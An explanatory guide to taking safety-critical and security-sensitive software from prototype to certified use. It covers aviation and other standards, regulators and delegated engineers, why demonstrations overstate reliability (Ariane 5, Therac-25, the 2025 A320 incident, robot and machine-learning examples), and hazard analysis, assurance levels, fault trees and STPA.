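# Taking safety-critical and security-sensitive software from prototype to certified use

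## What certification is and who takes part

Certification is the process in which an authority decides, on evidence, that a product is fit for a stated use. Software needs it where a failure could kill people or a leak could do serious damage, as in flight controls, reactor protection, railway signalling, infusion pumps and passport chips. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes safety certification as an assurance to society at large that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Industries and countries organise the work differently, but in Rushby's account somebody always examines the maker's argument that the system is safe and judges whether the evidence justifies that claim.

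Developers build a prototype to find out whether an idea works. They choose the inputs, watch it run, and lose perhaps an afternoon's work if it crashes. Certified software is used by other people, in conditions the developers do not control, after an authority has accepted the evidence for its safety or security. It may have no more functions than the prototype. Most of the extra years are spent documenting why each part of the software exists, how it could fail, and who checked it.

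Safety concerns harm from failures, such as an aircraft pitching down because a sensor broke or a programmer overlooked a case. Security concerns harm from an adversary, who will search for an input that nobody tested. Work on both starts from requirements, which are statements of what the product must do or must never do, precise enough to check. Verification checks that the product meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are the right ones for the intended use.

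Rushby illustrates the difference with an airliner's fuel system. Verification can show that the software pumps fuel between the tanks as its requirements prescribe. If those requirements let too much fuel collect on one side, the software passes every test but the aircraft is still out of balance. Based on incident reports up to 2011 and some anecdotal evidence, Rushby thought that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

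Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in its intended use. DO-178C, the main document on aircraft software, defines it more narrowly as the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence and evidence that a product or process satisfies given requirements (quoted in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). In aviation, checking that those requirements are right is mostly part of the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which happens outside DO-178C.

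### Laws, standards and accepted means of compliance

Every applicant must comply with the law. In the United States, Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs the approval of aircraft types, and Part 25 contains the airworthiness rules for large transport aeroplanes (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). Such rules mostly state outcomes. For example, Part 25 requires failures with worse effects on the aircraft to be less probable, but it does not specify how a software team should demonstrate this.

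A standard is a technical document that an industry or professional body writes, and it has no legal force of its own. RTCA, a non-profit body in the United States, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. DO-178C is not free, and Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) report in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* that they joined RTCA to get access to it.

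An accepted means of compliance is a regulator's notice that an applicant who follows a particular standard will have shown compliance with a particular rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each issued one for DO-178C, respectively *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both agencies call the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means". An applicant who uses the FAA's means must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, an applicant who uses a different means must show an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for each product or article separately.

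DO-178C is formally optional, but *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists it as the primary means of getting civil aviation software approved. Rushby explains that alternatives are hard to use because an applicant with a new method has to show that it satisfies the intent of each objective it replaces, and DO-178B, the previous edition, did not state the intent of most objectives.

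DO-178C comes at the end of a chain of documents, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces for a large aeroplane in Europe. The chain starts with CS-25, EASA's certification specifications. These lead to ARP4754A, which covers development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761, which covers their safety assessment. The documents for components come last: DO-178C for software, DO-254 for electronic hardware and DO-160G for environmental conditions.

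Other fields have their own standards, and each has its own scale.

| Field | Standard | What it grades | Scale, mildest to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C | Airborne software, by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft | Level E to Level A |
| General industry | IEC 61508 | A safety function, by how dependably it must reduce risk | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4 |
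| Cars | ISO 26262 | A hazard and the safety goal against it, by severity, exposure and the driver's ability to keep control | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D |
| Medical software | IEC 62304 | Software, by the injury it could contribute to | Class A to Class C |
| Railways | EN 50716 | Software, by the integrity its function demands | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 |
| Security products | Common Criteria | The depth of an evaluation of the product's security | Evaluation assurance level (EAL) 1 to 7 |

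The letter grades can confuse newcomers because A is the strictest grade in aviation but the mildest in cars and medical software. Common Criteria differs more fundamentally because its levels measure how closely an evaluator examined the product. A high level does not imply that a breach would be especially dangerous or that the product has more protective features.

It is much easier to establish whether a company followed a standard than whether following it makes software safe. Ferreira and colleagues quote one expert who called belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and its relatives "superstition, not science or engineering". Rushby was less harsh, noting that as of 2011 no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. But Rushby credited this partly to factors outside the standard, such as honest accident investigation, slow-changing designs and a small number of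 companies with long experience, and concluded that nobody knew exactly how well the approach worked, or why.

That record no longer holds. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false sensor data. The software did what its requirements prescribed, so the crashes still support Rushby's view that the weakness lies in the requirements.

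### Who does what

The applicant is the company that asks for approval, usually the manufacturer. It bears the burden of proof even when a supplier wrote the code. Under section 21.20 of Title 14, an applicant for a type certificate must show compliance with all applicable requirements, tell the FAA how it has done so, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied.

The regulator decides which rules apply, agrees what evidence will count, examines that evidence and grants or refuses approval. The FAA's certification service has, by the FAA's own count, more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff. Hampton (2015), an assistant inspector general who audited the agency, put the industry under its oversight at 1,600 approved manufacturers and more than 200,000 aircraft. Regulators cannot look at everything, so they examine some projects more closely than others. *A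 Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the factors that determine how closely they look at a software project: the software's level, the complexity of the product, the novelty of the methods, the applicant's experience and the service history of related systems.

Delegated engineers do much of the remaining certification work. In the United States, the FAA appoints individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives (DERs), to determine whether technical data complies with the rules. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)* distinguishes company DERs, who approve data only for their own employer, from consultants who work independently. The FAA can also delegate to a unit inside a manufacturer under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Hampton reported that one manufacturer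 approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft in this way.

Rushby concedes that letting a company's own employees act for the FAA looks like a conflict of interest. The defence is that insiders know the system better than any outsider could, and that the FAA could not otherwise put enough people on the job. The FAA insists that it has never let companies certify themselves, since these delegates act under its supervision. To protect them, it has required ODA holders since 2022 to investigate every allegation that managers interfered with their work and to report the results.

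The FAA can withdraw authority it has delegated, as it did with Boeing. According to Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, the FAA stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing them. After eight months of comparable findings, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority on 20 July 2026. These certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory, so the comparison is good evidence about inspection but almost none about delegated judgements on a new design.

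The trend is towards designated organisations rather than individual designees. In October 2025 the FAA replaced its rules for these organisations with a new order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). The trade association NATA expects the order to reduce the number of individual designees over time, because organisations are easier for the agency to manage (*FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135*, 2025).

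An independent assessor is someone outside the development team who examines the evidence. Under Common Criteria, the assessors are private testing laboratories, which check the vendor's documents, run their own tests and search for vulnerabilities, while another body oversees the laboratories. The vendor picks the laboratory, and Ferreira and colleagues record the complaint that vendors may shop for one that is cheaper, quicker or less thorough. Aviation has a related weakness because company DERs are paid by the firm they check. Neither field has found a way to get enough well-informed experts whom the applicant doesn't pay.

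The operator is the airline, hospital or power company that uses the product, along with the pilots, clinicians or controllers who work with it. Approval always depends on assumptions about what they will do. For example, an aircraft comes with a flight manual and a maintenance programme, and the evidence for its safety holds only if its operators follow both.

### Why aviation approves aircraft and not software

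No aviation authority certifies software on its own. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* defines a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and the FAA approves software as part of the product's type certificate. A piece of equipment, such as a radio, can get its own authorisation, which covers the software inside, if it meets a technical standard order (TSO), the FAA's minimum performance standard for that type of equipment. Installing the equipment in a particular aircraft requires a separate approval.

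The reason is experience with interactions between systems. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the leading-edge slats to retract during take-off. Thrust reversers help an aircraft brake after landing, and slats are surfaces on the front of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. An examiner looking at either system alone would have had little reason to consider the other. All the interactions are present only in the complete aircraft, and Rushby doubts that anyone can still examine them all even there.

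A supplier that advertises a "certified" operating system for aircraft is selling software with a package of evidence that a certification applicant can reuse, not software that has been certified by itself. The FAA allows this reuse for software such as operating systems and libraries, but the applicant has to show that the evidence still holds in the new aircraft. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, a database or a smart card can be certified by itself against a document that defines the scope of the evaluation.

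### The path from prototype to use

Whatever the field, the work runs through roughly the same steps.

1. Engineers look for the hazards, meaning the ways in which the whole system could contribute to harm, and rank them by severity.
2. They turn the hazards into requirements, and the severity fixes how much rigour each component needs.
3. Developers write the software and verify it against the requirements by review, analysis and test, and sometimes by mathematical proof.
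4. Evaluators attack it, or look for the openings an attacker would use.
5. The people who will operate the system try it in realistic conditions and train on it.
6. The applicant assembles the evidence into a case, and the authority approves or refuses it.
7. After release, the applicant and the operators watch for problems, and each change sends part of the work back to an earlier step.

Real projects return to earlier steps long before they reach the last one. In another of Rushby's examples, fire in the cargo hold is a hazard, so the designers add an automatic system to detect and suppress it. They must then ask how that system could fail and what new hazards it introduces.

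The regulator gets involved earlier than a newcomer might expect. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a process that begins with a briefing on the proposed aircraft. Next comes the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet, with special conditions where the ordinary rules do not fit. The applicant then drafts certification plans that specify the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use for each regulation. The FAA evaluates these plans before the main test phase, so a company that arrives with a finished product and test results has skipped the stage at which both sides agree on what the results should prove.

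Aircraft certification ends with three kinds of certificate. The type certificate approves the design, including the software. The production certificate approves the factory's ability to repeat that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers each aircraft built. According to the FAA, certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended type takes three to five. Certification of the 737 MAX, an amended type, ran from January 2012 to March 2017.

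### Machine-learning models

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that no programmer chose. It may have a handful of them or many billions. The developers fix the general form of the calculation and collect examples, such as photographs of runways with the runway's position marked. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit these training data closely. Since a model can do well on examples it has in effect memorised, the developers check it on held-out test data, which they didn't use in training. A good score on the test data is evidence that the model copes with new examples of the same sort, but only weak evidence that it copes with fog if neither set of photographs contained any. Nobody can point to the parameter that implements a given requirement, the way a programmer can point to a line of code.

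## Why software that works in a demonstration fails in operation

A demonstration is a short run on a few inputs, but in operation the same software may run for years on thousands of machines. Success on those few inputs does not show that the software will handle others. A program that gives the right answer for 30 and for 40 may still crash on 35, whereas an engineer who has seen a bridge carry forty tonnes can be fairly sure that it will carry thirty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software differs because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress that has to get too high first.

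### Faults that rarely cause a failure

A fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when some input triggers it. The best-known data on how often faults cause failures come from Edward Adams, who in 1984 analysed the design faults that IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini's summary, about a third of these faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such rare faults showed up because many customers were running the same software at once.

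In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) applies Adams's figure to a third of the customers' reports rather than a third of the faults, and infers that statistical testing can find at most the faults behind two-thirds of all failures. This is probably too pessimistic, because Adams also found that a fairly small number of frequently triggered defects caused most of the harm. The rarest third of the faults should therefore account for much less than a third of the failures.

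Rare faults matter because a program can contain many of them and run on many machines. Ladkin and three other specialists agreed in 2004 that good practice left fewer than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. If a program of a million lines has 1,000 faults, and 333 of them each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, those 333 together will make any one machine fail about once in 15 years. A one-hour demonstration has roughly one chance in 130,000 of triggering any of them, but 1,500 machines running continuously will fail about 100 times a year in total.

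Debugging improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the frequently triggered faults are found first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in testing of a command and control system, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Any repair can also introduce a new fault.

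### Wrong or missing requirements

A developer who misunderstands what the system must do will build the wrong thing but still demonstrate it successfully. In 1995, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and traced 44 percent of them to the specification. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints the analysis unchanged because its lessons remain valid, though the sample is so small that the percentage is only a rough guide. Rushby attributed nearly all flight software incidents to the specification, perhaps because aviation's checks on code catch most of the programming errors that get through elsewhere.

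The classic case is Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The software that failed had come almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never failed this way, so it had a far better record than any demonstration could have given it.

According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement. One part of their software aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. It kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight because, on Ariane 4, this had allowed an interrupted countdown to restart quickly.

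During those seconds the software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number did not fit. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The back-up unit had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer mistook the failed unit's diagnostic data for flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

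The developers had looked for this type of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, both to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and because they believed the other three could not get too large. They were right about the horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody was required to check that assumption again.

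Testing missed the error because the many simulations of the complete flight used software stand-ins for the two reference units. Engineers had originally intended to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board found their arguments technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Simulations run after the accident with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

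The second unit gave no protection because it ran the same software on the same data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards that are supposed to be independent. According to Lions, the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, which a spare unit does help with. The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

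### Conditions that nobody tested

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched without pilot input and lost about 100 feet in smooth air. The US National Transportation Safety Board counted 22 minor injuries in its preliminary report of January 2026, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* summarises. Investigators found that one of the computers controlling the elevators and ailerons had malfunctioned, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

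In a statement quoted by AirInsight, Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. An energetic particle can flip a single bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1, without damaging the hardware. Ladkin was already asking software developers in 2005 whether their program would still work if a particle flipped a bit of its code. But these bit flips are much rarer on the ground than at cruising altitude, where there is less air overhead to absorb the radiation, so one will seldom occur by chance on an ordinary test bench.

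The weakness potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, and European and US regulators issued emergency directives in late November. Most aircraft needed only a software change, in many cases a return to an earlier version. Fortune reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix, according to *Single event upset*, a page by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity.

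An older version was safe, which suggests that a software update had introduced the weakness. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, pointed fellow specialists to a trade-press article that linked the grounding to an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight, but warned that some of the article's information might be misleading. If the link is right, engineers created one hazard while trying to remove another. Radiation is still only the likely explanation for the JetBlue flight. Airbus wrote "may", and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* calls it a potential cause.

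### Who chooses the inputs and who operates the system

Littlewood and Strigini point out that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. Engineers call the inputs and conditions a program meets in use, and how often each occurs, its operational profile. The same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another because their profiles differ, and in 1993 nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

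People who give demonstrations have good reason to ignore the operational profile and show what works, which can hide large differences in reliability between tasks. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model of the same name for controlling robots, which DeepMind tested on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists some of the results: the robot closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. DeepMind published these figures itself, but a company that showed only a video of one successful attempt at each task would make the three look equally reliable.

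Developers also use their own system differently from the people who will work with it, because they know to avoid actions that cause faults, such as pressing a certain button twice. Users can also become faster than the developers, which contributed to the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents in 1993, describe a fault that appeared only if the operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds. Hospital staff had become that fast by typing the same commands every day. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the failure until a hospital physicist explained that they had to type quickly. Boeing also misjudged its users when it assumed that airline pilots would recognise and counter a failure of MCAS on the 737 MAX within seconds.

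### What a 96 percent success rate means over a shift

*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), another Chinese report, describes a proof of concept for the same robot model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96 percent of the time.

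That is impressive for a humanoid robot, but judging it for a production line requires assumptions, because DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If each attempt is one bracket, the robot handles one bracket a minute for eight hours, and the attempts are independent, it would make 480 attempts per shift and fail at about 19 of them, or about one every 25 minutes.

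| Success rate per attempt | Average failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failure | Chance that ten demonstrated attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 19 | 3 in a billion | 66% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 0.8% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | 62% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.048 | 95% | 99.9% |

The last column shows why a short demonstration is poor evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time will get through ten attempts without a failure about two times in three. Spectators would struggle to tell a 99 percent robot from a 99.99 percent one, even though the 99 percent robot fails a hundred times as often.

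The number of attempts also affects how precisely a test measures the success rate. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its measured rate would also be 96 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 86 and 99 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the plausible range would narrow to about 95 to 97 percent.

The success rate also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. If the robot drops a bracket, notices and picks it up again, the line loses a few seconds. If it puts the wrong bracket in the right container, that bracket may end up in a car. Failures also come in clusters, for example when somebody fills a bin badly, so a worker who has to step in every 25 minutes on average may be interrupted rarely in the morning and constantly in the afternoon.

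### Learned components

A machine-learning model can fail in the same ways as other software, and it is also unusually sensitive to changes in its input data. If the inputs stop resembling the training data, because a hospital buys new scanners or a camera gets dirty, the model keeps producing answers that may look as confident as before. Sometimes the inputs look familiar but the right answer for them has changed, which is harder to notice.

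The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-record software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts. The model had stopped being useful without any change to its code, because Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant. Before the pandemic, a fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many feverish patients had a virus instead.

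Models also learn incidental cues, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the reason for it. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied this in networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the images from one hospital in their data showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from another. They found that networks could identify an image's hospital almost without error, and in these data the hospital alone was a good guide to who had pneumonia. A network trained on images from both hospitals did markedly worse on images from elsewhere. Testing on held-out images from the same two hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the cue works there too.

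Newer and much larger models have the same problem. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) tested six leading models on medical benchmarks. The models often still answered questions about an image correctly after the researchers removed the image. Some of this may be reasonable inference from the text, since a patient's age and symptoms narrow down the diagnosis. But if a model can answer a question without the image, its correct answer is not evidence that it can interpret the image.

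A model may also answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, these five averaged 86 percent.

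The drop to 86 percent means that many of the errors occur on questions the model can answer, so a single successful try gives no warning of them. These errors are harder to avoid than errors on a few questions that the model always fails, which a developer could find and keep away from the model. The researchers built the set from questions that some model had already got wrong, so 86 percent is not an estimate of reliability in ordinary use. But they argue, fairly, that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst.

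### Questions to put to a demonstration

Most of these questions take a minute to ask, and a team that has done the work will have the answers in writing.

- Who chose the inputs, and may a visitor supply some? Ask for a random sample from real operation.
- How many attempts were there, including the ones before the audience arrived? A percentage without the number of attempts is nearly worthless.
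- What counts as a success? Ask whether retries, restarts and help from an engineer count as failures.
- How many times a day will the system do this in use, on how many machines, and how many failures does that imply?
- What happens after a failure? Ask to see one, and ask who would notice it and how long they would have to react.
- Who was operating it? If it was a developer, hand it to a nurse, pilot or line worker who has never seen it, and also to one who has used it for long enough to be fast.
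- Which parts were real and which were simulated, and what evidence shows that the simulated part behaves like the real one?
- What did the developers assume about the environment, where did they write it down, and which of these assumptions come from an earlier product?
- Do the back-ups run the same software or depend on the same sensor?
- Is this the version that will go into use? The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 came from an update to a security product that was already running on millions of computers.
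- For a learned component, where did the test data come from? Ask for results from a site that supplied no training data, and for repeated runs on the same input.

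## From hazards to requirements and levels of rigour

Engineers who want to certify an aircraft begin with the harm it could do and work back to the software. Their main guide is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which they use with ARP4761A, the latest edition of the safety assessment standard. Practice under ARP4754B is still settling, and in June 2026 SAE International issued *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* on points that companies may need explained before applying them.

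Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which they do early in the design and update as the design changes. They list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing the aircraft on the ground, and ask what happens if the aircraft loses each function, performs it wrongly or performs it at the wrong moment. Each answer is a failure condition, a state of the whole aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. The engineers classify each failure condition by the severity of its effects, and the class determines the target rate for that condition. They then choose an architecture, such as two computers instead of one, and divide the target among its parts. They also assign each part a development assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorously its developers must work.

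### Severity classes and target rates

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the classes and rates for large aeroplanes. The table's last column adds the DAL that normally follows from each class.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | A |
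| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or pilots too overloaded to do their job reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The same malfunction can belong to different classes at different moments. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes a worked example, published by SAE, of a wheel brake system for an imaginary airliner. If all the wheels lock during the take-off run, the target is 1 in 10 million before V1 and 1 in a billion after it. V1 is the speed above which the pilots can no longer count on stopping before the runway ends. Unwanted braking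 of one wheel, without locking, also gets the strictest target if nobody would notice it.

A failure's classification also depends on what the pilots can do about it. The FAA lets engineers count a pilot's response as a mitigating factor if they verify that pilots will recognise the problem and have time to act. Boeing wrongly assumed this about pilots of the 737 MAX.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all systems combined. They then assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them to get one in a billion for each. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed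 to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but warns that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

These rates apply to hardware failures and to the system as a whole. Software gets a DAL instead, because it does not wear out and any error is present in every copy from the first day. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on a disciplined process to find the errors. The European agency EASA explained in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) that a target such as one in a billion then becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as DAL A. EASA had wanted to call that level a safety objective in its own right, but dropped the idea after Airbus and others objected.

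A level A program therefore comes with no evidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. Learned functions may need both a DAL and a target failure probability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns such a function both, with the probability taken over the conditions in which it will operate. Security engineers handle sabotage in a separate threat analysis, because neither a failure rate nor a DAL covers it.

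### An invented example: automatic brakes

In this invented example, an airliner has automatic brakes that engage after landing. Two computer channels control the brakes, which come on only if both command it. Unwanted braking above V1 during takeoff could send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the engineers class it as catastrophic.

They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the unwanted event and branches down to its causes. The top event is "automatic brakes engage above V1". An AND gate below it joins two branches, because channels 1 and 2 must both give a false command. Each branch has an OR gate under it, because any one of several causes is enough, such as a failed processor or a short circuit in the output.

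Suppose each channel gives a false command once in 100,000 hours, each flight lasts an hour, and both channels pass a self-test before take-off. The chance that both fail on the same flight is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target.

Without the self-test, a channel stuck on "brake" could go unnoticed for months, because it has no effect until the other sticks too. If mechanics checked the channels only every 1,000 hours, the average rate of both sticking would rise to about 1 in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the target. For a catastrophe that needs two failures, the FAA limits the chance that one of them is already present and hidden. If the remaining channel fails once in 100,000 hours, that limit is 1 in 10,000, so a mechanic or a self-test would have to check these channels at least every ten hours.

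Now suppose both channels run the same program, which wrongly registers a landing when the ground-speed signal drops out and returns. Both channels receive the same signal, so both command braking at the same moment. If this happens once in 10 million hours, the true rate is a thousand times higher than the rate calculated by multiplication, and better hardware would not reduce it. To meet the target, no more than about one in 11,000 of a channel's false commands may come from a cause it shares with the other channel.

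In a real project nobody would know how often the error occurs, because anyone who knew of it would fix it, so engineers cannot simply give software its own failure rate in the fault tree. They look separately for shared causes, which can be physical as well as in software. Two channels may sit in the same compartment, take power from the same supply or lie in the path of the same burst tyre.

Even experienced engineers miss things in such analyses. SAE's brake example began with one computer and one hydraulic circuit, and the safety assessment led to a second hydraulic source and a second computer channel. Bozzano and colleagues, including Boeing engineers, reanalysed the designs with automated tools and found that a flaw affected more of them than SAE had reported.

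### Trading one level A item for two at level B

The shared program could cause a catastrophe by itself, so its developers would have to work to level A. The designers could instead give each channel a different program. In *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues give the rule from ARP4754A, the previous edition, for events that happen only if several items fail together. For a catastrophic event, the designers may develop either one item to level A or two items to level B, with any others at level C or above.

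Either option requires two kinds of independence. The functions must not share requirements that could contain the same mistake, and the items must not share a development process that could put the same mistake into both. Two teams that write different programs from one set of requirements meet only the second condition. A mistake in the requirements would reach both channels, so those requirements must still be developed at level A.

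The trade does not always save money. Sorokos and colleagues use illustrative costs of 50 for an item at level A, 40 at level B and 20 at level C. Two items at level B would then cost 80, more than the 70 for one item at level A and one at level C.

It is also hard to show that two programs at level B are as safe as one at level A. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which different people separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Safety depends on the two programs failing independently, which is much harder for an assessor to check than whether two teams worked separately.

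### How the car industry rates hazards

Car makers face similar hazards but grade them differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs up to C3, for harm that fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid.

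Only the top rating on all three scales produces ASIL D, the strictest level. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, until only ordinary quality management remains. Sudden full braking on a motorway might rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. The same fault at walking pace in a car park might rate S1, E4 and C1, which requires no ASIL.

Aircraft engineers get much less credit for exposure and control than car engineers do. If an aircraft is approved for landing in fog, they must usually assume that there is fog. They may take the pilots' response into account when they classify a failure, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes. ISO 26262 uses the percentage of drivers who could avoid harm. These percentages are less precise than they look, because few companies have tested enough drivers in a real emergency to tell 85 percent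 from 95, and that difference alone changes the ASIL by one level.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and gusting wind. Its software held back reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels, until sensors showed that it was firmly on the ground. The left wheels touched down about nine seconds after the right ones. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Because the software worked as specified, a fault tree that covered only component failures would not have included this accident.

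Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), is a method for finding such cases. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, both people and computers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.

For every command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. In the invented aircraft, one such unsafe control action is "the controller commands braking above V1". Finally, they look for what could cause this, including causes that involve no broken part. For example, the controller may register a brief loss of signal as a landing, or a pilot may select the wrong mode.

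In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson applied STPA to a wheel brake example from ARP 4761. According to the conclusion quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a specialists' mailing-list discussion, STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

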